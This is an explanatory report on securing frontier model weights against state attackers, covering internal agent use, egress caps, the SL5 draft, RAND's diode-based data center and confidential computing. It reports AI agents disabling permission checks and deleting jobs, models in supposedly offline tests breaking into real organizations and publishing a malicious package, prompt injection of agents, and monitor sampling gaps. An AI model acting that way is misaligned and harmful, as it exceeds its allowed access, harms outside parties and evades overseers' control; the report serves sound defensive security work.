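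The verification server needs strong protection because it holds another full copy of the weights, and an attacker who controlled it could make it approve any output. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it on separate hardware with simpler software, possibly under a different team. Since no customer is waiting for it, it can run slowly and stay almost entirely behind an air gap. It takes in logs and needs to send out little more than a verdict on each answer, so its egress cap can be far lower than would be practical for a public service. The logs also have to record what customers actually received, and the seeds have to come from a source that the serving machine can't influence.

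Replay can also help developers find bugs, which gives them a reason to adopt it even if they aren't worried about theft. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had gone unnoticed for weeks. It stopped Claude from choosing the most likely tokens, so replies to English prompts sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters. Karvonen's team found that replay could detect simulated bugs of this general kind. It could also detect within about 300 tokens when a server was running a cheaper, heavily compressed version of a model.

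## Internal use and evaluation before release

Developers run their newest models on networked machines before selling them, and they never sell some of them. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it to customers, as it had with its other frontier models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its staff used the model for research, training, security and product safeguards, and that it sometimes ran without a person operating it.

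Anthropic's August report covered two successors to Claude Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 2 was the stronger, and staff used it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic told Axios, for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release. The report nevertheless described Model 2 as "heavily" used inside the company.

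Withholding a model from release removes some of the exposure, because customers can't send it text and the developer doesn't need to put copies in cloud regions around the world. But a thief looking for Anthropic's most capable weights in August would have wanted Model 2, which was running on machines that employees and their agents used all day.

### How staff reach an unreleased model

Most of this use now goes through agents. An employee gives the agent a task, such as finding out why an experiment crashed. A control program sends the task and any files the model needs to a server that holds the weights. The model outputs a command, perhaps to open a log, and the control program runs it and sends back the result. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model signals that the task is finished.

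The weights stay on the server, but the server has to accept text from the control program, which often runs on a machine that can also reach the company's code, internal documents and the web. An attacker who takes over an employee's laptop can send requests to the model server and look for the same kinds of flaws that a customer's input might exploit. The attacker can also plant instructions in a web page or a code package and wait for an agent to read them, a technique called prompt injection.

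Anthropic's August report considered hijacked agents in connection with biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the argument, anyone who could reliably hijack agents would have a strong reason to use them for free computing, and no large scheme of that kind has been discovered. This is fair evidence that hijacking many agents is hard, but much weaker evidence about a state that needs to succeed only once, against one company.

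A hijacked agent could also do damage without accessing the weights. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merges into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), and that software presumably includes some of the code that protects the models.

### How much text researchers' agents produce

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on internal use. Its September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that in mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Agents ran for a combined 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday by a person. A November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day.

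That fourfold rise fits the trend that Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Emberson valued the researchers' usage at the same list prices.

The dollar figure puts a ceiling on how much text the agents write. Suppose output costs $25 per million tokens. Anthropic charged that much for Claude Opus 4.6, but OpenAI's researchers mostly use OpenAI's models and may use several at different prices, so the figure is only an assumption. A researcher who spent the whole $2,400 on output would get

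2,400 / 25 = 96 million tokens,

or about 0.2 gigabytes at 2 bytes per token. A thousand such researchers would produce about 0.2 terabytes a day. If output cost $10 per million, the ceiling would be 0.5 terabytes.

The real amount is lower, because the bill also covers input, and an agent sends the model its files and its own earlier steps again and again. In the small sample that Rinberg and colleagues collected, models took in about 20 times as much data as they sent out. If input costs $5 per million tokens, then every million tokens of output comes with $100 of input, and the $2,400 buys only about 19 million tokens of output, or 38 megabytes per researcher. Developers usually discount text that the model has read recently, which would raise the figure. But billed output normally includes the model's hidden reasoning, which doesn't need to leave the server, and excluding it would lower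 the figure.

If the agents' control programs and experiments also run on the site, most of the remaining text can stay there too, and only the part that the researcher reads has to leave. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours without a break would get through 144,000 words, which is less than a megabyte of text.

The table applies these amounts to a thief who wants 3 terabytes of weights and can use the entire outflow.

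| What leaves the site, for 1,000 researchers | Amount per day | Time, full weights | Time, weights compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the output $2,400 could buy | 192 gigabytes | 16 days | 23 hours |
| Output after paying for input | 38 gigabytes | 78 days | 5 days |
| Only what people could read | 0.9 gigabytes | 9.5 years | 7 months |

The last row requires a connection that carries only text. A remote desktop, which streams pictures of a screen, sends far more data and would need a much higher cap.

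The first two rows may also need adjusting for heavy users. With 1,000 researchers and the August figures, the top 100 would together have used at least $700,000 a day, more than the whole group would have used if everyone had matched the median. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November some were using as much as $23,000 a day. If the average is five times the median, the ceiling is about 1 terabyte a day. The last row would stay the same because reading speed doesn't rise with spending.

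Heavy internal use also requires more copies of the weights. At the earlier middle estimate of 2.1 billion tokens per replica per day, 1,000 researchers at the median would need about 45 replicas if they paid only for output, and up to about 190 if most of their tokens were input. A handful of replicas could serve a staff of occasional users.

### What developers say about securing these models

OpenAI and Anthropic have said more about the rules for internal models than about where the machines are. On August 7, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have hacking abilities that the company's safety framework classifies as critical. It then required staff to run the model in "higher security research environments", which the September post doesn't describe.

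Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports that the company decided in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because staff use of agents had outgrown older access controls and monitoring. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

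Blocking by default means that a machine can send data only to approved destinations, so an intruder can't simply upload the weights to a rented server. This is a large improvement on an open network, but it isn't an air gap, because an attacker can still try to send data through the approved connections.

Anthropic also reviews a sample of what its internal agents do. One monitor reads both the request and the response. According to ai.rud.is, the August risk report gave its sampling rates as 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of everything else. At 0.2%, this monitor would miss a run of 350 exchanges entirely about half the time, if it picks exchanges independently. A second monitor, which reads only the model's side, covered all the reasoning responses from common agent programs. By the end of August, Anthropic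 had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

In one case in the risk report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with what ai.rud.is calls very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on the sensitive clusters.

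The agent in this case didn't take any weights, but the case is a bad sign for a defense that depends on knowing who is using a sensitive cluster and what they are doing.

Anthropic also reviews new models before staff can use them widely, and its August report has a section on this review. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, including one that tested whether the model would try to steal its own weights.

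### What evaluation adds

Testing for dangerous abilities often requires versions of a model that customers will never get. Evaluators may test early checkpoints, or a version trained further to refuse fewer requests. Each version is another full set of weights that a server has to hold while the tests run. Tests without the usual filters don't need an extra copy, because the filters are separate from the weights.

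Outside evaluators normally work through an API, and they add an access point on machines that another organization configures. The tests also give the model tools. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking ability, the model gets a computer, a fictional scenario and the task of breaking into another machine to find a hidden piece of text. The computer it controls sits in a sandbox, but the model itself runs somewhere else, so even a well-sealed sandbox needs one connection, to the API. The network rules have to allow that connection and block all others.

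Some tests deliberately provide internet access, since a sealed exercise can't fully show what a model would do on real networks. The UK AI Security Institute did this in July with Claude Mythos 5 and other models. It ran one challenge 122 times, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep hacking tests offline by default. Before allowing an exception for an unreleased model, it will work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

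### Tests that were only supposed to be offline

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. Anthropic began looking through its own records two days later and found a simpler failure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations during capture-the-flag exercises. The instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online.

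Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the setup. Neither knew about the open connection until the July review, although the first of the three incidents happened in April. The two victims that Anthropic was initially able to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, an unreleased research model that Anthropic believed was offline scanned about 9,000 targets on the open internet and broke into one company's application.

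The first search used an AI agent to look through about 141,000 runs and missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organization. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection, such as public internet addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

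Anthropic acknowledged relying largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. A simple test might have exposed the mistake by trying, before each run, to reach an outside address from every machine the model could control and confirming that the attempt failed. Anthropic now asks evaluators to verify isolation before every evaluation and to monitor the network while the model works.

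The incidents didn't expose any weights. Anthropic said the tests ran on separate infrastructure without access to the company's sensitive internal systems. But the same mistake could happen on a network that holds weights, giving a thief a way out that the developer believed was closed. As RAND's expert said, accidental connections are routine even on secret networks. A developer that claims to keep a model on an isolated network needs to test that claim repeatedly, because a network that was correctly configured at first may not stay that way.

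### What researchers would lose

Cutting models off from outside networks during internal use would make them less useful to the people who build them. An agent that hits an unfamiliar error looks up the documentation or searches online for someone who had the same problem. Behind an air gap, it would have only what staff had copied in. A company can keep internal copies of manuals, papers and popular code libraries, but they go out of date, and nobody can predict everything a research project will need.

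Outside code would arrive more slowly on a closed network, because someone has to bring it in and check it. Researchers often install a new library within minutes of deciding to try it, and a thorough check can take much longer than the experiment. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which includes a closed research network, would require all outside data to stay in a separate area until it passed automated screening and human review. It would also require testing and a cryptographic signature for any code that runs on the machines closest to the weights. A researcher who changes a few lines and reruns the program dozens of times a day would find that requirement hard to work under, unless most experiments could run elsewhere.

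Remote work would also be harder. Agents keep running overnight, and by June the heaviest 1% of users at OpenAI were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, across several agents at once. A researcher with an ordinary laptop can check on the agents from home. If access requires a secured room, an agent that goes wrong at 8 p.m. may waste the whole night unless someone works a night shift.

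Agents also depend on the company's own systems. OpenAI reported that fewer researchers were asking other teams for technical help because agents had become good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. To fix these problems, an agent needs access to the code, the logs and the state of the machines. If these stay outside the closed network, the agent can't help with them, but moving them inside means more of the company has to work there.

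OpenAI's experience in the summer gives a rough measure of the disruption, although its restrictions fell short of an air gap. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran isolated programs for training. It later restored the service with many more restrictions. Computing used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Part of the drop occurred because the company deliberately paused training its newest models for two weeks.

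The August restrictions on Astra allow a cleaner comparison. In the week after OpenAI moved the model into its more secure environments, the number of chips running Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. The number running other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, which implies that total use dropped by only about 2%. Researchers therefore used nearly as many chips as before, but far fewer of them for the model that most needed protection. One week of data is too little to show how much of that drop would have lasted once teams had adapted.

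### Whether internal use is easier to enclose

The opposite view is that internal use is a good candidate for a closed network, because the users are few and known. A developer can vet its employees, issue their computers, decide where they work and discipline them if they break the rules, none of which it can do with millions of customers. Employees also have to accept some inconvenience that would send a customer to a competitor. One site could hold all the copies of the model they need.

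RAND's 2024 summary of SL5 allowed internal deployment outside the isolated network, while the 2026 SL5 draft puts it inside. In the draft's threat model, Thiergart and colleagues give a reason for the change. As AI takes over more AI research, they expect a frontier model's economic value to come increasingly from the developer's own research and less from serving customers. On that view, a rival state would most want the internal copies, and a developer would have good reason to pay to protect them.

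The small amount of data that has to leave also favors enclosure. People can read so little that a text-only link for 1,000 researchers could run under a cap thousands of times smaller than one terabyte, or about a thousand times smaller if they read all day. Incoming data is the harder problem, because agents need fresh code and information much more than they need to send anything out.

There are also more internal users than it may sound. At OpenAI, use of agents has spread from engineers to the rest of the staff. Each agent is also a user, and an attacker may be able to mislead it through the text it reads. Some of the people who work with a developer's models aren't employees. According to ai.rud.is, about 50,000 people at outside vendors gave feedback on Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026, and only the vendors had vetted them. Contractors got access to Mythos Preview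 through a vendor. A developer using a closed network would have to let such people into the network or limit them to models whose theft the developer could tolerate.

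## Designs for inference that protects the weights from states

Two designs from 2026 would isolate the machines that run a model about as strictly as the machines that train it. One is the draft SL5 standard, which the nonprofit SL5 Task Force released in March. The other is RAND's August plan for a purpose-built "secure inference data center". The draft suits a model that a developer's own staff and agents use all day, while RAND's building would serve a limited set of users with special needs. A developer that rents its machines doesn't control the building or the staff, so its main option is confidential computing, which encrypts the weights to keep the machines' owner from reading them.

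### The attacker in the SL5 draft

The draft assumes an attack by about 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything public. The attackers can spend years and up to $1 billion, and can use access their government has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft with help from security staff at AI companies. They thank Jason Clinton of Anthropic and OpenAI's security chief, among others, but note that a mention doesn't imply endorsement.

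The draft isolates inference as well as training because its primary use case is a company close to fully automating its own AI research. It adapts a US government catalog of security controls, one of which covers separating publicly accessible systems from internal ones. The draft marks that control "not applicable" because the SL5 network has no publicly accessible systems, so customers on the internet cannot send requests to a model inside it.

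The developer sets a capability threshold for this protection. The weights of models above it, called "covered models", may exist in readable form only inside weight enclaves, which are small air-gapped networks within the larger one. Everything that reads the weights runs there, including training, inference, fine-tuning and research on the model's inner workings. Less capable models can run outside the enclaves.

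### One request through the SL5 network

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wants to use a covered model to find out why an experiment failed. The researcher goes to a secured room, which the draft calls a Red Zone, and enters through a pair of interlocking doors. The room follows the construction rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where secrets are handled, with shielding against stray radio signals and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. The terminal has a wired connection to the SL5 network.

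The request travels from the office to a data center that may be in another state. It passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The network isn't connected to any outside network, but its long-distance links run through places where a nation-state could reach the cable. One of the draft's main open questions is whether any number of encryption devices can protect such a link against a nation-state.

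At the data center, the request reaches the boundary of a weight enclave, which lets in approved code and requests to the model. The request stays encrypted until it is inside an accelerator. The accelerator blocks the surrounding computer from reading its memory, decrypts the request and runs the model. It accepts only code that the developer has tested and signed, including the small programs that carry out single operations. Nobody can log in and type commands.

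Software inside the enclave then trims the answer, for example by removing the model's hidden reasoning. The trimmed answer passes through a hardware device that limits the flow of data out of the enclave, then goes back through the encryption devices to the researcher's screen.

If the model is working as an agent, its answer may be a program to run. That program runs outside the enclave, in a confined environment on the wider SL5 network, and the agent sends the results back in as a new request. The draft allows unreviewed code to run as long as it can't reach the weights, because automated research would produce code much faster than people could review it. An agent can therefore test ideas on small models fairly freely, but an experiment that retrains or examines the covered model itself has to go through testing and signing first.

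The rules about people look harder to follow. The draft sorts staff into five levels of vetting, and only those at the top level, described as the level for custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Every terminal is in a Red Zone. Taken literally, these rules would require each researcher who uses the model to have top-level vetting or a constant escort who has it, which seems unworkable for a company with a thousand researchers. The draft also expresses doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

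Material from outside is another weak point. The draft requires screening it, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current methods do not stop a sophisticated attacker. A poisoned document could still steer an agent inside the network, although the agent would have no connection for sending anything out.

### What crosses the enclave boundary

The agents' programs run outside the enclave, so everything an agent writes to control them crosses the boundary and counts toward the cap. At the earlier estimate of 38 gigabytes a day for 1,000 researchers, an intruder in the enclave who used all of that traffic could send out compressed weights in about 5 days.

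The draft suggests having the covered model write only a high-level plan, which a less capable model outside the enclave carries out. If plans make up a twentieth of the text, the 5 days become about 100. The less capable model will make mistakes that the covered model would have avoided, so the developer gives up some research quality for the lower cap.

A thief who got the weights out of the enclave would still have to get them out of the air-gapped network, a second barrier that a connected serving fleet lacks. Under the draft, developers should calculate the cap themselves from the size of the model and the attacker they expect, rather than use a fixed number. According to the draft, the method fails if the model isn't much larger than its necessary output.

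Each enclave must fit in a single facility and may not connect to other enclaves. Any transfer too large for the cap travels on encrypted drives. This is a minor inconvenience for inference, since a site needs one delivery per model version. It is a much bigger problem for training across several sites, which normally exchange updates for all the weights repeatedly. Thiergart and colleagues mention swapping drives once a day as a speculative workaround and accept that such training may prove infeasible.

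A delivery also puts a complete copy of the weights on something a person can carry. The cap does not protect that copy, so protection comes from encryption and a rule that two people, at least one of them a top-level custodian, must approve any operation on the weights.

### RAND's building for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers how to run a finished model safely, but not how to train one. The design resembles a building-sized version of the tamperproof device that RAND had hoped for in 2024. RAND places the design at SL5.

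The design has three main parts. Partitions divide the facility into separate zones, so that controlling one doesn't give an attacker control of the next. Data diodes let data cross some boundaries in one direction only. Formally verified protocols control what passes between zones. Engineers have mathematically proved that these rules for exchanging messages are correct.

RAND's Steve Comer and the consultant William Young presented the reasoning behind a data center of this kind in March, in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026). The paper doesn't use RAND's later name for the facility, but its design choices match RAND's summary so closely that both probably describe the same project. Comer and Young began with the losses they wanted to prevent and a generic data center, then removed every step and feature the data center could do without. They compare the result to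 a factory.

- **Availability:** the service can be slow and intermittent.
- **Software and connections:** the software is fixed, and there is no networking.
- **Equipment:** engineers design it for this one purpose.
- **Physical deliveries:** few things may enter the building.
- **People:** as few as possible work on site.

Comer and Young argue that the usual approach, adding security controls to a general-purpose system, has "limited upside" because every feature left in the system must be defended.

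### How a data diode works

A common kind of data diode is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software can make data flow backward. A firewall, by contrast, is a program that filters traffic, and an attacker who takes it over can change what it lets through.

Ordinary network software doesn't work over such a link. When a computer sends a file over the internet, the receiver confirms what has arrived, and the sender repeats anything that was lost. A diode blocks these confirmations, so the sender has to include extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors, or send everything several times.

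A chat with a model needs traffic in both directions, so a facility needs at least two diodes, one for requests and one for answers. The list below reconstructs how a request could pass through RAND's components, though the detailed design may arrange them differently.

1. The user's request goes to an intake computer outside the protected zones. It gives the request a number, converts it to a fixed format and sends it through the inbound diode.
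2. A small checking device in the first zone discards anything that isn't a valid request of permitted length, and passes the rest on.
3. The second zone holds the weights, which staff brought in by hand. The model writes its answer there.
4. Another checking device confirms that the answer has the right format and length, and sends it through the outbound diode.
5. A delivery computer outside matches the answer to the request by its number and returns it to the user.

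An attacker who takes over the delivery computer can't use it to send anything into the building, and one who takes over the intake computer can't use it to get anything back. Most intrusions rely on a two-way connection, which lets the attacker try something, see the result and adjust. Here the attack would have to go in disguised as a valid request, take over one zone after another without the attacker's guidance, and send the weights out disguised as answers.

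The outbound diode alone doesn't prevent this last step, because it controls only the direction of the data. At 1 gigabit per second, 3 terabytes could leave through it in under 7 hours. Prevention therefore depends mostly on the checking device in front of the diode. Formal verification matters for this device because a proof covers every possible message, not just those tested, provided the description of correct behavior is right.

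Suppose the engineers prove that each outgoing message contains at most 4,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. One message can then carry at most

4,000 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 66,000 bits,

or about 8.3 kilobytes, and a thief would need roughly 360 million answers to get out 3 terabytes. At 10,000 answers a day that takes 99 years, or about 6 years if the thief compresses the weights 16-fold. A popular public service sends hundreds of millions of messages a day, so the same device would hold a thief there up for a day or so. The proof guarantees the size of each message, but the long delay comes from having few users.

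The proof also doesn't show that the tokens are the model's actual output, so replaying some answers on a trusted machine could still help. It covers only the parts that engineers choose to verify, and RAND reserves formal methods for "high-assurance components". The accelerators and the software that runs the model are probably far too complicated to verify in full, so it makes sense to surround them with small devices that engineers can verify.

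### What RAND says is ready

According to RAND, developers could build such a facility today with proven technology, although it thought nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. Data diodes and formal verification have long records in other fields. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim is about the components, and no working facility has yet shown that they can run a frontier model together.

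RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Emergency response is an odd use for the service if it is as slow and intermittent as Comer and Young describe, because a team dealing with a flood needs answers immediately and at unpredictable times. Perhaps the facility would supply plans in advance, or the August design is faster than the March slides suggest.

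Slow connections would delay agents most. If each exchange takes an extra minute to pass the checks, a task with 300 exchanges takes five hours longer. The developer could put the agent's tools inside the building, but the software there is fixed, and agents constantly write and run new programs. The SL5 draft addresses this with a wider air-gapped network around the enclave. RAND's design seems better suited to single questions with long, considered answers.

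Keeping the software unchanged also has drawbacks for the operator. Developers often update their serving programs to make them faster, and they install security fixes. In a sealed facility, each update requires a new review and possibly a new proof. Known flaws therefore stay in place longer than on a public server, though they are less urgent because an attacker can hardly reach them.

### Confidential computing on someone else's machines

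Confidential computing is designed on the assumption that the attacker may already control the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could run a model on a cloud company's hardware without letting the company see the weights. It is probably the paper that Habryka cited in his dispute with Anthropic's staff. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, built Anthropic's hacking exercises.

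The serving program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. When the program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of its code and signs a statement containing that fingerprint, a step called attestation. The program adds its own temporary encryption key. A key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If they match, it sends back the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this program can read it. The program then fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them inside the protected area and loads the model.

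A user's software can check the same statement and encrypt the prompt so that only the approved program can read it. The answer comes back encrypted too, so the cloud company's own software only passes along data it can't read.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several conditions for this to work. The developer and the host must both be able to inspect the program's source code, since whoever writes it could make it leak. They also need proof that the running program was built from that code. The cleanest method is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and gets an identical file. The program should contain as little outside software as possible.

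The key service needs just as much care. If the developer uses the cloud company's own service, which is the convenient choice, an attacker who gets into the developer's administrator account could edit the access policy and collect the key. The cloud company could do the same. For models at SL4 or SL5, the paper follows RAND in requiring that the key be created inside the protected area and never leave it. The developer also has to withdraw approval from old versions of the program. Otherwise an attacker can start a version with a known flaw, which will still pass the check, and use the flaw to get at the weights.

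Even a perfect implementation of confidential computing leaves the serving program exposed, because the program has to read prompts from strangers. A bug like those researchers found in Triton and vLLM would let an attacker run code inside the protected area, where the weights are unencrypted. Confidential computing also doesn't limit how much data the program sends out, so the developer still needs to cap that amount.

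### Where current chips fall short

The SL5 draft relies on the same technology inside its weight enclaves and finds three gaps in the chips on sale today.

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a flaw in that processor also weakens the accelerator's security. The accelerators proposed in the draft would do both themselves, whatever the rest of the machine does.

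Chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, although RAND requires protection against them at SL4 and SL5. The guarantees therefore don't cover the scenario Habryka described, in which a cloud company has unlimited access to its own hardware. The draft asks for chips that detect tampering and can erase their secrets in response.

The third gap involves sequences of approved operations. Serving a model normally involves copying data between parts of memory and sending out finished answers. Each operation is harmless on its own, but an attacker who controls the order might copy weights into the memory that holds answers and then send them out. Thiergart and colleagues consider two remedies promising. One is to have the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. The other is to merge many small operations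 into a few large ones and verify that none of them leaks.

Confidential computing can also leave part of a fleet unprotected if the fleet uses several kinds of chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, points out that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator itself. Copies of Claude that run on TPUs would therefore lack this protection.

### The slowdown

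Estimates of how much time encryption on this scale takes vary widely. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the lowest, comparing the same workloads on the same server with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four chips and about 3% on eight. Serving software in its ordinary configuration lost 30% to 40%, and training lost 10% to 13%.

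The arithmetic itself runs at full speed. The first source of delay is the encrypted channel through which the main processor gives the accelerator its jobs. Each job took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on, so the added time per step is

Δ*t* ≈ *n* × 12 microseconds,

where *n* is the number of jobs in a step. In one test a step needed about 185 jobs, which predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28, on a step that had taken 4.5. If the software records the whole step in advance and submits it as one job, most of the delay disappears. In a simplified test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

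The other source is traffic between accelerators, which the chips also have to encrypt. Encryption slowed the links between them by about 10% to 18%, and no software change removes this slowdown. It matters more when a model needs many chips. Asad and Grunseid used a single server with eight chips, while a 3-terabyte model would need 24 or more, so the loss for a frontier model could be higher than 3%. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has an apparent interest in a low figure, though they explain their method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

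Older hardware with less tuning lost more speed. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two smaller models on a single H100, an earlier Nvidia chip. Throughput fell by 15% and 17% of the normal speed, the measure used in the Blackwell study. They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divided the difference by the slower speed. They advise operators to plan for 15% to 25% more capacity. They didn't measure where the time went, so it isn't clear how much software improvements would help. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that in tests on the H200, a chip between the H100 and Blackwell, the penalty shrank as requests got longer and the server handled more of them together.

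Protection slows loading a model much more than running it. In one of the Blackwell measurements, data moved from the main processor to the accelerator at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without it. If 24 chips share 3 terabytes and load in parallel, each needs about 36 seconds to load its share instead of 2.4. This delay would matter little to an operator who rarely restarts machines.

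None of these studies tested whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assume that the technology keeps out people with physical access, but the SL5 draft contradicts them. For a developer worried about states, this lack of testing matters more than losing a few percent of speed.

### The three approaches compared

| | SL5 draft | RAND's data center | Confidential computing on rented machines |
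|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker assumed | A state's top-priority operation, including insiders | The most advanced states | Anyone who controls the machine's other software, including the host; current products exclude physical attacks |
| Who can use the model | The developer's staff, in secured rooms, and their agents | A limited group that can accept restricted connections | Any customer with an account |
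| What may leave | Trimmed answers under a hardware cap; larger transfers on encrypted drives | Data that passes the diodes and verified protocols | Whatever the approved program sends |
| Readiness | Early draft, aimed at 2028 or 2029; current chips fall short | Components exist, according to RAND; design and prototypes come next | On sale now, without the physical protection that SL4 and SL5 require |

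Of the three designs, confidential computing is the only one that lets ordinary customers use the model and the only one in wide use, but it offers the weakest protection against a state. In a survey reported by VentureBeat, 18% of organizations ran it in production and 57% were testing it. However, an industry group that promotes the technology helped produce the survey, and most of those organizations have no frontier weights to protect.

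A developer could combine these approaches. The SL5 draft already requires confidential computing inside its enclaves, so that an intruder who takes over a server still can't read the accelerator's memory. A developer could also keep its strongest model on an SL5 network for research, lend a copy to a facility like RAND's for government work, and sell access to a weaker model running on rented machines.

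Timing may be the hardest part. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The institute, which hosts the project, thinks that on the current path companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, the earlier of the Task Force's two target years. Companies can switch within months only if the buildings and chips are ready beforehand, and chipmakers need years to add a security feature because it has to be in the design before production starts.

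## What isolated and restricted inference costs

US agencies have run frontier models on isolated networks since 2024, and their experience gives some idea of the expenses and delays involved. They isolate the models mainly to protect the secret data that users type in, and protecting the weights is a side benefit. But an operator who wanted only to protect the weights would face many of the same problems.

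### Frontier models on classified networks

In May 2024, Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies, as Manson reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (2024). A Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. The project took 18 months and included overhauling an existing supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could theoretically get access. The service went live nearly 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public, and the agencies still had to test and accredit it. The static model could read users' files but not learn from them, so one user's secrets couldn't surface in another's answers. Manson gives no price and no schedule for newer models.

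The US nuclear weapons laboratories got a newer model faster. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* described a plan to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that scientists from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia also use. In May 2025, OpenAI staff and armed guards brought the weights of the o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that o3 was running on Venado, which by then was on a classified network.

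OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April, so the weights reached the laboratory within weeks of its release and were in classified use within about four months. But OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the laboratory's announcement, so the scientists were already a generation behind. The announcement doesn't include a price.

The Defense Department's classified networks are a larger market. In July 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the prototypes built under these contracts became the basis for tools now on classified networks. The $200 million is a poor measure of the cost of isolation, because it is a ceiling and covers development for many purposes. OpenAI's contract, for example, ran for two years and included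 work on logistics and intelligence (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and the startup Reflection. The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified work. The announcements left out when the models would be available and what the companies would be paid, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

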